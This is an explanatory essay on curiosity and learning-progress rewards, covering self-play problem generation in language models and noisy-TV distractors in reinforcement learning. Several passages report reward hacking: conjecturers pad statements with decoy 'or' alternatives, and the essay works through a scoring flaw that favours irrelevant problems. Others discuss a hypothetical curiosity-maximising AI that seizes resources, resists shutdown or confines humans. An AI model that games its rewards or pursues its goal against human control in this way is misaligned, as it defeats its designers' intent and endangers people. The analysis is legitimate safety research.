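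In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build these limits into the definition of information. They start from the standard cryptographic idea that a generator is strong if no program with a reasonable running time (one that grows no faster than some power of the seed's length) can distinguish its output from coin flips without the seed, except with a negligible advantage. Whether data contains a pattern thus depends partly on the observer. They define epiplexity as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed computing budget, and time-bounded entropy as the randomness that remains for an observer with that budget.

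By this measure, computation alone can create information. Their example is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that became better than any human player by starting with only the rules of its games and no human data. Traditional information theory implies that it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training method are both short. The same limits that make the encryption device so rewarding also make chess and mathematics worth studying. A reward that excluded everything an ideal reasoner could deduce would exclude those subjects too.

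Epiplexity does help distinguish AlphaZero from the encryption device. When the key appears, almost a million bits stop looking random, but the agent's model grows only by a key and, the first time, a cipher program. A reward for growth in the model, rather than for bits saved, would therefore be small. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity as a guide to choosing training data, not as a reward. An agent that maximised it could find other tricks. For example, it could endlessly simulate artificial worlds such as Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules for cells on a grid produce a variety of moving objects, and learn how the objects behave. Finzi and colleagues point out that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure a model has learned is relevant to a particular task.

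### Schmidhuber's later account of interestingness

Schmidhuber has since revised the theory in a way that bears on these objections. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that an agent has to decide what to study before it knows how much it will learn, so past progress is useful only as a guide to future progress. In their conference slides, *Position*, Schmidhuber and Herrmann define interestingness as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement". They have in mind self-improving systems that are meant to create the data and problems they learn from.

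In this account, the agent adds a new object to its compressed record of the past and considers how much shorter the combined description could become. An object is most interesting when it allows a shorter description of the old record, or when the record allows a shorter description of the object. A 256-bit cryptographic key fits this definition because it shortens a million bits of old data to almost nothing.

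Herrmann and Schmidhuber also study how an agent could predict its progress. Imagine a search that considers more and more complex models of an object, and let $s$ be the number of bits of model complexity it has added since the last breakthrough. Under two standard assumptions about which objects are likely, they prove that the probability of another breakthrough is approximately

$$2^{-s}$$

up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of the object's length. The proof involves running times that no real computer could reach, so they also ran about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion programs in three simple computing systems, with a limit of 100,000 steps per program. The remaining progress again shrank as the time since the last progress grew. They suggest that a practical system could track how recently it made substantial progress on each task. An encryption device would score very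 well under that rule, because it produces a breakthrough in every round. The theorem does not cover this case, since it concerns objects drawn at random and the agent has built the device to produce breakthroughs.

They do answer a broader worry, that their theory ignores the content of what the agent studies. They reply that taking content into account means choosing a different prior. With experience, an agent can learn that noisy data soon stops yielding progress, while a mathematical proof may keep yielding it for a long time. This should make the agent's forecasts more accurate, but it would not make the encryption device less attractive, because an agent with perfect forecasts would correctly expect almost a million bits from each round. Looks's weights address the problem more directly, because they change how much the progress is worth.

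### Curiosity as an AI's only goal

In 2023, the year he founded the AI company xAI, Elon Musk argued that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. The argument has some merit, since an agent that destroyed humanity would lose a rich source of data that it might be unable to replace. Herrmann and Schmidhuber list biological systems among the natural phenomena that offer an almost endless supply of regularities, and human societies are at least as complicated.

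But the argument works only if observing humans is more interesting than anything else the agent could do with the same resources. If curiosity means compression progress, this is unlikely. Much of human behaviour is either repetitive or too noisy to compress, while an encryption device returns nearly one bit of reward for every bit observed. An agent that cared only about this reward would have a reason to turn land, energy and materials into such devices and sensors. Yudkowsky argues in the same Stanford talk that agents with almost any goal have reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching them off. This would include an agent that maximises compression progress.

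Musk's supporters could reply that he means a richer kind of curiosity, one that values important truths over random keys. An AI with that kind of curiosity would have no reason to build encryption devices. However, someone would then have to specify which truths are important, and human safety would depend on getting that right. An AI that found humans more interesting than anything else would have a reason to keep them available for study, but it could still confine them or experiment on them.

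## Language models that invent problems for themselves

The encryption device is a thought experiment, but some language models already train on problems they wrote themselves, using a method called asymmetric self-play. One model, the conjecturer, writes problems, and another, the solver, attempts them. Often they are the same model with different instructions. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the conjecturer earns reward for problems that the solver gets right on some attempts but not all. The solver can learn from these problems, whereas it has no successes to learn from when it always fails and nothing left to learn when it always succeeds. As the solver improves, the old problems stop earning reward, so the conjecturer has to write harder ones.

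In chess, self-play pits two opponents against each other, and the rules keep both of them playing chess. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), most self-play theory covers contests of this kind, whereas a conjecturer that invents problems and a solver that attempts them have different roles and cooperate. Their reward depends on how hard the problems are, not on their subject.

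### A reward for problems of the right difficulty

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to write short Python programs and reason about them. The model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples of what it does. A Python interpreter runs each program to get the correct answer, so nobody has to mark the model's answers. The system discards programs that fail to run, use certain unsafe packages, or give different outputs when run twice.

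The solver makes several attempts at each problem. If $\bar r$ is the share that succeed, the conjecturer's reward for a valid problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Share of attempts that succeed | Conjecturer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring problems of moderate difficulty. The formula gives the most to the hardest problem that the solver gets right at least once, but on average it favours problems closer to moderate difficulty, because the solver often fails every attempt at a very hard one. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $q$, the expected reward is $1 - q - (1-q)^n$. With eight attempts this is highest, at about 0.65, when $q$ is about 0.26. A problem that the solver has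 a 1% chance of solving on each attempt earns only about 0.07 on average.

The reward for a valid problem depends only on its solve rate. A problem about a common programming error earns the same reward as one about an arbitrary way of shuffling letters if the solver gets each right a quarter of the time. Like the rewards for learning described earlier, this reward has no term for usefulness.

The reward is also only a rough measure of learnability. Zhao and colleagues describe it as capturing the model's expected improvement, but they calculate it from the solver's current success rate, without comparing the solver before and after training. Suppose a program scrambles its input through thousands of steps of arithmetic and returns the last two bits. The solver cannot follow the steps, so it guesses and is right about a quarter of the time. The reward for this problem averages 0.75 over many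 attempts, and would stay there even though the solver learns nothing. Running the program twice does not expose the flaw, because the program gives the same answer both times.

Even so, the method worked well. Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and tested it on standard coding and mathematics problems. Its average score rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Although the method trained it only on Python programs, its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, which shows that those programs were relevant to mathematics.

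Rewarding the conjecturer accounts for only part of the improvement. In a test on the general version of the same model, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, while the conjecturer wrote problems from instructions alone. The average score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, about four fifths of the gain from training both roles, which raised it to 46.8. A language model that has read a great deal of human code probably writes fairly sensible problems already, and a short training run may not change them much.

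### Relevance and elegance in theorem proving

Reward design matters more in longer training runs. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, built a Self-play Theorem Prover that writes and proves mathematical statements in formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer program can check every proof. They trained it for more than 50 rounds, compared with five in the closest earlier system, and found that they had to design the reward for writing statements carefully to keep the statements diverse and relevant.

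Their conjecturer receives a known theorem with its proof, together with a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses, and writes a new, related statement. Dong and Ma then keep a statement as training material for the conjecturer only if it passes three tests:

- The solver proves it on at least one attempt, but on no more than a quarter of them.
- The proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer received.
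- It passes a filter for elegance, which removes statements that are hard only in an artificial way.

They also re-weight the remaining statements towards the theorems the system has not yet proved. The lemma test checks relevance with little computation, because the proof checker can list which lemmas a proof used. The test ties each new statement to existing mathematics, but a statement whose proof uses a known lemma can still interest no one.

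The self-written conjectures gave the solver much more to learn from than the original problems did. At one point in training, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved theorems succeeded, whereas the solver proved at least 47% of the conjectures. The finished system proved 28.5% of the theorems in a standard collection, compared with 13.1% for the best previous method in the published version of Dong and Ma's paper. However, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that, despite filtering, the conjectures still tend to cluster on particular topics, even when the starting theorems are varied.

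### A long run with and without a guide

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied much longer training, measuring how many hard problems from a set chosen in advance self-play could eventually solve. They drew 5,000 formal problems from a large public collection, after removing those that existing provers found easy or could disprove. They then used another language model to remove statements that seemed impossible to prove because of errors in translation into Lean. This left 3,323 problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics.

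In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every target. For each target that it has not yet solved, the conjecturer sees the target and writes one simpler problem that should help with it, and the solver makes eight attempts at that too. A third model, the guide, scores the new problem. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. The conjecturer's reward is the product of two parts:

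$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

$R_{\text{solve}}$ is 1 minus the solve rate, as in Absolute Zero. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in that round.

The guide gives three marks: relevance to the target (0 to 5), the complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4), and redundancy (1 if the problem contains assumptions that the proof doesn't need, otherwise 0). If complexity is 3 or 4, the score is zero. Otherwise it is

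$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big)$$

A very useful lemma with a single, simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions scores the maximum of 8, but an equally relevant problem scores zero if its conclusion combines several unrelated alternatives.

Bailey and colleagues also ran the system with the guide removed from the reward, and the new problems drifted away from the targets. The share of problems with conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or" rose to over 80%, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the target set. With the guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

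Their example starts from an unsolved theorem about side lengths. By round 195, the guided conjecturer had written a related problem that assumes an order among the lengths, which a proof by cases needs. From the same theorem, the unguided conjecturer had written a convoluted statement full of alternatives. A much simpler statement of the same type is: "for every whole number $n$, either $n^2 + n$ is even, or $n$ is a multiple of 7, or $n + 1$ is a perfect square". The first alternative is always true, so a proof can ignore the other two. But an attempt that begins with one of the others fails, so adding alternatives can lower the solve rate without making the mathematics deeper.

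The unguided conjecturer gave the solver more usable problems than the guided one did, but the solver ended up solving fewer targets. Bailey and colleagues compared the versions by the share of targets the solver had solved at least once, and fitted a curve to estimate where that share would level off.

| Version | Share of targets solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | Levels off at 67.1% |
| Guide removed | Levels off at 65.5% |
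| Conjecturer left untrained | Lower than with the guide removed, but higher than without self-play |
| Conjecturer never sees the targets, no guide | No higher than without self-play |

The gap between the top two rows is small. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the full system's curve to random halves of the data, the estimate varied by about 1.1%, and when they left out the last 30% of the run, it fell by 1.6%, roughly the size of the gap. The full system's lead at every point in training is better evidence for the guide. The bottom row shows a larger effect. A conjecturer that never saw the targets wrote many problems that were difficult but solvable, and these did not help with the targets. Showing the conjecturer the targets seems to matter more than having a guide score its problems.

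The full system's estimated limit was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the ordinary method never solved, though it made about 8 million attempts in total, compared with the ordinary method's 4 million. The main run lasted more than 230 rounds and produced over 6 billion tokens (word fragments), using up to 64 graphics processors to write proofs and up to 128 groups of ordinary processors to check them. After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more targets than a version with 671 billion parameters solved in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which by then had been through 200 rounds and made about 1,600 attempts at each target.

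### Goalposts for a programming model

Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, applied a similar idea to programming. They began with 601 questions from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and looked for those that ordinary training could not reach. They kept a question only if all of the following failed on every one of 100 attempts:

- the untrained model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B;
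- every saved version of that model from three separate runs of reinforcement learning;
- the model that Zhao and colleagues had trained with Absolute Zero.

Jana and colleagues then ran another round of training on the remaining questions and removed any that the model could still learn to solve. They call the 146 questions that remained "goalposts".

The conjecturer, which they call the teacher, sees a goalpost and writes an easier version of it, the lemma. The system accepts the lemma if the solver succeeds on between 30% and 70% of ten attempts. The teacher then sees only the lemma and writes a harder version, the lift, which the solver should get right between 10% and 50% of the time. Within these ranges, for a solve rate $p$, the rewards are

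$$r_{\text{lemma}} = [4p(1-p)]^5 \qquad r_{\text{lift}} = 10p\left(\frac{1-p}{0.9}\right)^9$$

and outside them the teacher loses half a point. A lemma earns the full reward of 1 at a solve rate of 50%, and a lift earns it at 10%. The system also rejects a question that is too similar to an earlier one, because without this check the questions became more and more alike.

Neither formula includes the goalpost. The goalpost affects the teacher only as the text from which the teacher writes the lemma, and Jana and colleagues acknowledge that they do not check whether the lemma or the lift leads towards the goalpost. In one of their examples, the goalpost is to find how many squares someone in iron armour can reach on a grid where nearby magnets stop him from moving. The lemma is to find the largest connected open area in a maze, a sensible simplification. The lift adds diagonal connections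 and "complex patterns of walls", but has no magnets.

Another goalpost is to count the ways to climb to a certain stair without stepping down twice in a row. The lemma drops the restriction on stepping down. As worded, it has infinitely many solutions, because the climber can go up and down forever. The system still accepted it, because the teacher's program supplies the expected answers and the solver only has to match them on a few examples. Jana and colleagues observe that language models often reuse the surface story of a problem rather than its underlying idea, and often make a problem harder just by adding constraints. The guide in Bailey and colleagues' system was meant to discourage a similar kind of complexity.

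On 216 later LiveCodeBench questions not used in training, GASP solved 33.7% within 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero and 29.7% for the untrained model. The gain over Absolute Zero's unguided self-play is 2.5 percentage points, or five to six questions. GASP's figure is an average over three runs, and Jana and colleagues chose the saved version from each run that scored best on these same questions. For Absolute Zero they used one public model, which its developers had chosen for its results on a wider range of tests. This difference in selection favours GASP, but the difference in training length favours Absolute Zero, which trained for 350 steps while GASP trained for about 50. On HumanEval+, an easier programming test, Absolute Zero scored 83.5% and GASP 79.7% with a single attempt per question. This is roughly what one would expect if the goalposts concentrate learning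 on problems like themselves.

Together, the three runs solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at some stage, each on at least one of 100 attempts. The solver often could no longer solve a question by the next test, so these questions remained at the edge of its ability. The intermediate lemma seems to have been important, since three runs in which the teacher skipped it and wrote only hard questions solved just two goalposts in total.

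### Useless knowledge or a faulty reward?

Bailey and colleagues describe the drift as reward hacking, meaning that the conjecturer earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. This fits two failures. The solver may learn to prove long statements full of alternatives without getting better at the targets. Those problems would then be learnable distractors, like the archive in the two-room building. Alternatively, the solver may learn almost nothing from them and succeed on some attempts by luck. The problems would then be closer to a noisy TV, because the conjecturer would be earning reward for the solver's luck rather than for learnability.

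Researchers could distinguish the two by setting aside a few hundred of the late, complicated problems, training solvers on others of the same kind, and comparing how the solvers do on the set-aside problems before and after that training.

| Success on the set-aside problems | Success on the targets | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Useful practice |
| Rises | Does not rise | Learnable distractor |
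| Does not rise | Does not rise | Faulty measure of learnability |

The published results only partly settle this. They show that a larger supply of solvable problems does not guarantee more progress on the targets, and that the solver can learn problems of its own making. When Bailey and colleagues left the conjecturer untrained, the number of usable problems fell as the solver mastered the whole range that conjecturer produced. However, those were not the problems full of alternatives. The number of usable problems of that kind rose, which could mean that the solver was improving or that the conjecturer was getting better at producing problems with the right solve rate.

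A mixture seems likely. The solver trains on correct proofs of these statements, so it probably learns something about how to handle them, such as choosing the alternative it can prove. But if the conjecturer can lower the solve rate by adding decoys, the measure has a weakness. Bailey and colleagues report another sign that the measure depends on more than learnability. With a different training method, the solver's answers lost almost all their variety, so it either always solved a problem or never did. The conjecturer then received almost no reward, even though the solver may still have had more to learn.

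The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the model is being rewarded for lucky solutions, a designer can replace the solve rate with a direct measure of improvement. If the problems are learnable distractors, even a perfect measure of learning would reward them, so the designer has to specify what the learning is for. Whether the problems are useless also depends on the test. Bailey and colleagues measured progress on their 3,323 targets, and practice with complicated statements might have helped with other theorems.

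### Targets, judges and their weaknesses

These systems use a list of targets, a judge or both to specify what the learning is for. GASP uses goalposts, Dong and Ma compare conjectures with the theorems still to be proved, and Bailey and colleagues use a target list and a guide. A list is hard to exploit because the conjecturer cannot change it, but someone has to compile it, and it can become outdated. Jana and colleagues leave open how to replace a goalpost once the solver has reached it.

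*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes a filter that needs neither. It first removes theorems that are special cases of others. For example, it would keep "A implies A" and discard the same statement with a longer formula in place of A. It then gives priority to theorems that the system has proved before but cannot reliably prove again. Storing one of these as a lemma replaces a difficult piece of proof with a single step, which may let the system prove further theorems. This standard of usefulness is definite but internal to the search, so a theorem that leads only to more theorems nobody needs would pass.

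A judge is more flexible than a list, but the conjecturer can learn to satisfy the judge instead of writing helpful problems. Zhao and colleagues used a Python interpreter partly because models trained against a learned judge often learn to exploit it. An interpreter can check an answer but can't assess whether the question was worth asking. Adding a guide to assess this brings back the kind of judge that Absolute Zero was designed to avoid.

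Bailey and colleagues' scoring formula can reward the conjecturer more for a hard, tidy and irrelevant problem than for the most useful one. A problem that the guide marks as completely unrelated to the target gets 1 point for relevance, but it gains 3 more if it is simple and has no redundant assumptions, for a total of 4 out of 8. If the solver proves it on one attempt in eight, the conjecturer's reward is $\tfrac{7}{8} \times 4 = 3.5$. A perfect lemma that the solver proves on five attempts in eight gets $\tfrac{3}{8} \times 8 = 3$, or nothing if it is among the easiest 30% in its round. Multiplying by the relevance mark instead of adding it would weaken this incentive.

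There is no sign that the conjecturer exploited the gap during the main run. The guide's scores started high and stayed high, and the solver kept solving new targets. High scores alone are weak evidence, since a conjecturer that exploited the gap would also receive them. The counts of alternatives and the lengths of conclusions are only slightly better evidence, because the guide's instructions penalise complicated conclusions. Bailey and colleagues wrote those instructions after a long trial run, to penalise the flaws they had found in the generated problems. Under enough optimisation pressure, a conjecturer might find a flaw they had missed, much as Yudkowsky expects of a capable agent whose designers forbid bad behaviours one at a time.

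The guide also stayed fixed while the conjecturer and solver improved. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the steps that help will change as the solver learns. They suggest training the guide on which problems were soon followed by a solution to their target. Jana and colleagues describe a more direct method, SOAR, which rewards the teacher for the student's measured improvement on a set of hard problems. This leaves less room for problems that look useful but don't help, though scoring the teacher requires repeatedly training and testing the student. When the targets are extremely hard, the student may not improve for a long time, leaving the teacher with almost no reward to learn from.

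## Endless detail in the outside world

The outside world supplies a curious agent with plenty of distractors. A robot in a street can watch leaves, traffic and faces, and each contains some detail that its model does not yet predict. Some of this detail is noise, and some is structure that the model could learn. When the agent stops to watch something, it matters whether noise or structure kept it there, because the existing remedies for noise do not work on structure.

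### Televisions with a fixed set of pictures

A screen of static is pure noise, but a television that switches at random among a fixed set of pictures is partly learnable. An agent can learn what the pictures look like, but not which one will come next. With 30 equally likely pictures, an agent that has learned all of them still faces about 4.9 bits of uncertainty at every switch.

The television that Burda and colleagues put in their nine-room maze is also a mixture if its channels are a fixed set. Agents had an extra action that switched it to a random channel. The television slowed learning, but in some long runs the agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The random order of the channels is enough to explain the delay, because a prediction-error reward would have kept the agents watching even after they had learned every picture. The experiment is therefore evidence about noise,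 and the learnable pictures may have made no difference.

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) tested agents in simulated 3D mazes. Each two-minute episode used a new maze, and agents earned 10 points each time they reached the goal. In modified versions, a television filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view. It showed either random pixels or a picture chosen at random from a set of 3, 10 or 30.

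Savinov and colleagues compared a plain agent, which earned only the task reward, with agents that also earned an intrinsic reward. One intrinsic reward was prediction error, another was for covering new ground on a map that the other agents could not use, and a third was the team's own reachability bonus. For this bonus, the agent remembers what it has seen in the current episode, and a network estimates how many steps apart two observations are. The agent earns a high bonus only for an observation more than a few steps from everything in its memory. A new television picture is one step from the last one, so it should earn little. The table gives the average task reward over 30 runs.

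| Agent's reward | No television | 3 pictures | 10 pictures | 30 pictures | Noise | Noise triggered by an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 27.0 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| Task and prediction error | 23.8 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Task and reachability | 41.6 | 24.3 | 26.6 | 18.5 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| Task and map coverage | 56.7 | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

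The second row is weaker evidence of capture than it appears on its own, because the plain agent in the first row also lost more than half its score and had no curiosity to capture. The map-coverage agent lost about a third, although its bonus did not depend on the television. The television evidently lowered scores in other ways, perhaps by covering part of the view.

Comparing the prediction-error agent with the plain agent under the same conditions is a fairer test. Without a television, the prediction-error agent earned 88% as much as the plain agent. It earned 81% to 96% as much with the pictures, and only 66% to 78% as much with noise. Curiosity therefore reduced earnings by about the same proportion with the pictures as with no television, and by clearly more with noise.

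The reachability bonus worked better than prediction error, and *Prioritized Generative Replay* (2024) found the same when it reused the noisy mazes to test a different learning system. In one comparison, that system earned an average of 21.9 with the reachability bonus and 9.3 with prediction error. However, the bonus measures how far away something is, not whether it is useful. The agent also empties its memory after each episode, so it can earn the bonus again in the next one by returning to a distant room full of irrelevant detail.

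### Distractions that were already there

Savinov and colleagues also saw agents become distracted in ordinary mazes without a television. The prediction-error agents learned to fire their gun until they ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed what they saw. In a version with no task reward, these agents scored 72 for map coverage, compared with 191 for the plain agent, which had no reward to learn from. They still covered less of the map when the gun was removed, scoring 87 to the plain agent's 217. After watching videos of the runs, Savinov and colleagues suggested that the agents got stuck near walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most.

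Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the robot and the carpet. A wall's texture is structure, since it stays the same when the agent looks back at it. The mazes also had new textures in every episode, so the agent usually had another wall to study. But the explanation is a hypothesis based on videos, and the agents were rewarded for prediction error, not for learning. If their models were too weak to learn the textures, the walls would have acted like noise. Measuring whether the agents' predictions of the walls improved would help settle the question.

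A clearer case comes from Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player drives through mazes to rob banks. Whenever the car leaves a maze and enters again, the banks move to random places. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, describe an agent with a prediction-error reward that drove in and out perpetually, dropping dynamite whose explosions it could not predict either. Their remedy is to train the model to predict how variable the next observation will be, and to subtract that from the error:

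$$r = \lVert s' - \hat\mu \rVert^2 - \lambda \, \mathrm{Tr}(\hat\Sigma)$$

Here $s'$ is the next observation, $\hat\mu$ is the model's prediction of it, $\mathrm{Tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ is the total variance the model predicts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the subtraction. An agent with this correction escaped the trap, as one would expect if noise was the cause.

Burda and colleagues found that a curious agent could score lower than one acting at random in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. They suggest that such failures may occur because exploration has little to do with the score or because the agent explores badly. They did not observe capture by randomness in their game experiments, so something learnable may have occupied the agents, but a low score alone cannot show what it was.

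The same kind of attraction helped in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern, which gave the agent more to predict, so it kept hitting bricks and collected points as a by-product. If the game had awarded points for something else, the brick patterns would have distracted the agent.

### A robot that watches what it can learn

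Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe a curious warehouse robot that becomes distracted by another robot whose goal it does not understand. They present this as a case of random dynamics, but the second robot presumably follows a program. Its movements would then look random only until the first robot worked out the program, so a reward for learning could also keep the first robot watching.

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, tested such a reward in a setting where the agent could choose between noise and structure. Their simulated robot stands in the middle of a room and can only turn. Each quarter of the room contains a different kind of object, and the robot can see only one kind at a time:

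- A static object never moves.
- A periodic object moves back and forth between two places.
- A noise object moves in random directions.
- An animate object responds to something else. Depending on the experiment, it visits nearby toys, takes part in a chase, hides when the robot looks at it, or copies another object after a delay.

Each animate behaviour had a predictable version and a more random one, which made eight versions in all. Even in the predictable version of copying, the robot could not predict the first object, which moved at random. It could completely predict the second, which later repeated the same path.

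The robot's reward is learning progress. To measure the old error, the robot keeps an older copy of its model that slowly follows the current one:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \gamma \, \theta_{\text{old}} + (1 - \gamma) \, \theta_{\text{new}} $$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the old copy follows. When Kim and colleagues compared the model with a copy only one update old, the two were often too similar to give a useful reward, and the robot showed no preference for any object.

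With the slower copy, the robot soon concentrated on the animate objects, then moved on once it could predict them. Three other rewards, for prediction error, unfamiliarity and disagreement between several models, tended to fix the robot's attention on the noise object. Robots with these rewards learned more slowly than one that turned at random. The progress reward gave the fastest learning on seven of the eight behaviours, tied for fastest on the eighth, and gave the most accurate final model on six. *Learning in Social Environments with Curious Neural Agents* (Sano, De Freitas and colleagues, 2020), from the same group and using the same environment, reports that the progress reward gave the most accurate final model on all eight. The figures from Kim and colleagues show only the best five of ten runs, so typical results may have been less consistent.

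Kim and colleagues count the robot's preference as a success, because its goal was to predict all the objects with as little data as possible. If its job had instead been to guard the static object and raise an alarm if anyone moved it, the same behaviour would count as capture. The robot would still spend its time on the chase, because the reward does not depend on the job. The capture would be temporary, since the chase was a finite distractor that the robot eventually learned to predict. A crowd of real people would probably occupy it for much longer.

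The animate objects were also less of a burden in this experiment than they might be elsewhere, because the robot received the objects' coordinates rather than camera images and its model had a separate network for each group of interacting objects. Learning about the chase took up the robot's time, but it didn't use the networks the robot needed for the other objects.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

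Hou and colleagues applied learning progress to images with Learning Progress Monitoring, the two-network method described earlier, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The network that estimates the old error learns from a short queue of recent errors, and the agent earns no intrinsic reward until the queue is full.

The table lists their tests with distractors.

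| Test | Distractor | Result with Learning Progress Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of handwritten digits | A 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9 | The reward fell to zero after about 150 training steps |
| 3D maze with 2,176 positions | A wall of random pixels | The agent visited 1,434 positions |
| The same maze | A random photograph whenever the agent chooses to stay idle | The agent visited 1,340 positions |
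| A car in a valley | Random numbers in place of the true observation | Coverage was 67.0%, compared with 76.5% without the distractor |
| Three Atari games | A random photograph whenever the agent chooses to stay idle | Scores changed by −3.9%, −4.7% and +0.3% |

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' correction took about 400 steps to remove the reward for noise on the digits, and for part of that time it favoured the random transitions. Hou and colleagues report that their agent visited more positions than any of the alternatives in both noisy mazes. In the car test, the agent with the best coverage without noise fell from 91.2% to 61.0% when the distractor was present.

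Learning Progress Monitoring had a smaller advantage, or none, without noise. In the noise-free maze, a rival method did best, with 1,276 positions compared with about 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring. In the noise-free car test, it came fifth out of seven. Its lead in the noisy car test was also uncertain, because coverage varied by about 15 percentage points across only five runs.

Every distractor in these tests was random. The photographs come closest to having structure, because they come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tens of thousands of pictures that an agent could in principle learn. But the model makes a single prediction of the next image, and its best single prediction for a random photograph is an average of the whole collection. Once it has learned that average, it can make no more progress. A more powerful model that could represent the full range of possible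 photographs would have much more to learn from the same screen, and would receive a progress reward for learning it. Resistance to this distractor may therefore depend partly on the model being simple.

Hou and colleagues also tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The intrinsic reward declined as the agent became familiar with the places it could reach. After about 20 million steps, the agent entered a new region, the intrinsic reward rose sharply, and the agent then found parts of the game that scored points. The rise helped in this game, but the intrinsic reward would rise in the same way if the new region contained only an archive of irrelevant facts.

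### Video behind a task

A distractor can use up a model's capacity as well as an agent's time. Burda and colleagues found that curiosity based on predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment where they tried it. They suggest that small, irrelevant details may dominate the prediction error.

Video playing behind a control task would make this problem worse. Suppose a simulated robot arm occupies 5% of the image and a film of a busy street fills the other 95%. If the model's error is averaged over all pixels and starts out the same at every pixel, the film has 19 times the weight of the arm. Predicting the film 6% better then reduces the total error by more than predicting the arm perfectly. A model with limited capacity will therefore tend to use it to predict the street, and a progress reward calculated from the same error will tend to favor the street too.

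A short film loop is a finite distractor, because the model can eventually memorise it. New footage from a street camera is closer to an unbounded one. The model can learn some patterns once and reuse them, such as that a car moving left will usually keep moving left. But new cars keep arriving, and no earlier frame shows what they will look like, so there are always new facts to learn. The same footage also contains noise.

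A designer can make the film count for less by having the model predict a compressed description of the image instead of its pixels. Burda and colleagues got better results with such descriptions than with pixels, even when the descriptions came from an untrained network with random weights. But a compressed description may leave out something the task needs.

### Searching datasets for surprises

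Data analysis has a similar supply of detail. A dataset with 40 columns contains 780 pairs of columns to compare and 9,880 groups of three, and most of these comparisons won't interest anyone. A person usually chooses among them by starting with a question, but a system that explores on its own needs another way to choose.

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, chose Bayesian surprise. This is the same measure of belief change as the information-gain reward, applied to a language model's beliefs about a scientific hypothesis. In a simple version, where the hypothesis is either true or false, the surprise is

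$$r = p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the model's probability that the hypothesis is true before it sees the result of the analysis, and $p$ is its probability afterwards.

Suppose the system tests whether customers whose surnames begin with K return more shoes. The model initially gives this a 5% chance, then raises the probability to 95% because the data seem to support it. The surprise is about 3.8 bits. If the system instead tests whether a drug helps patients, and the probability rises from 50% to 95%, the surprise is only about 0.7 bits. The system's reward is more than five times as large for the surname finding, although that finding matters far less.

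The system need not always prefer silly hypotheses. If the model's beliefs are accurate, a hypothesis with a 5% chance will usually turn out to be false, which is not very surprising. The model can expect at most 0.29 bits from testing it, compared with up to 1 bit for the question about the drug. The risk is greater when the model's beliefs are inaccurate, because implausible hypotheses then succeed more often than the model expects. In either case, the formula does not account for how much the answer matters.

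Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 real datasets from fields including biology, economics, finance and behavioural science. With the same budget, it produced 5% to 29% more findings that the language model rated as surprising than competing methods did. This shows that the search works, but the measure of success is close to the reward itself. In a more independent check, experts in the relevant fields also found two-thirds of the system's discoveries surprising, so the model's ratings did not merely reflect gaps in its knowledge.

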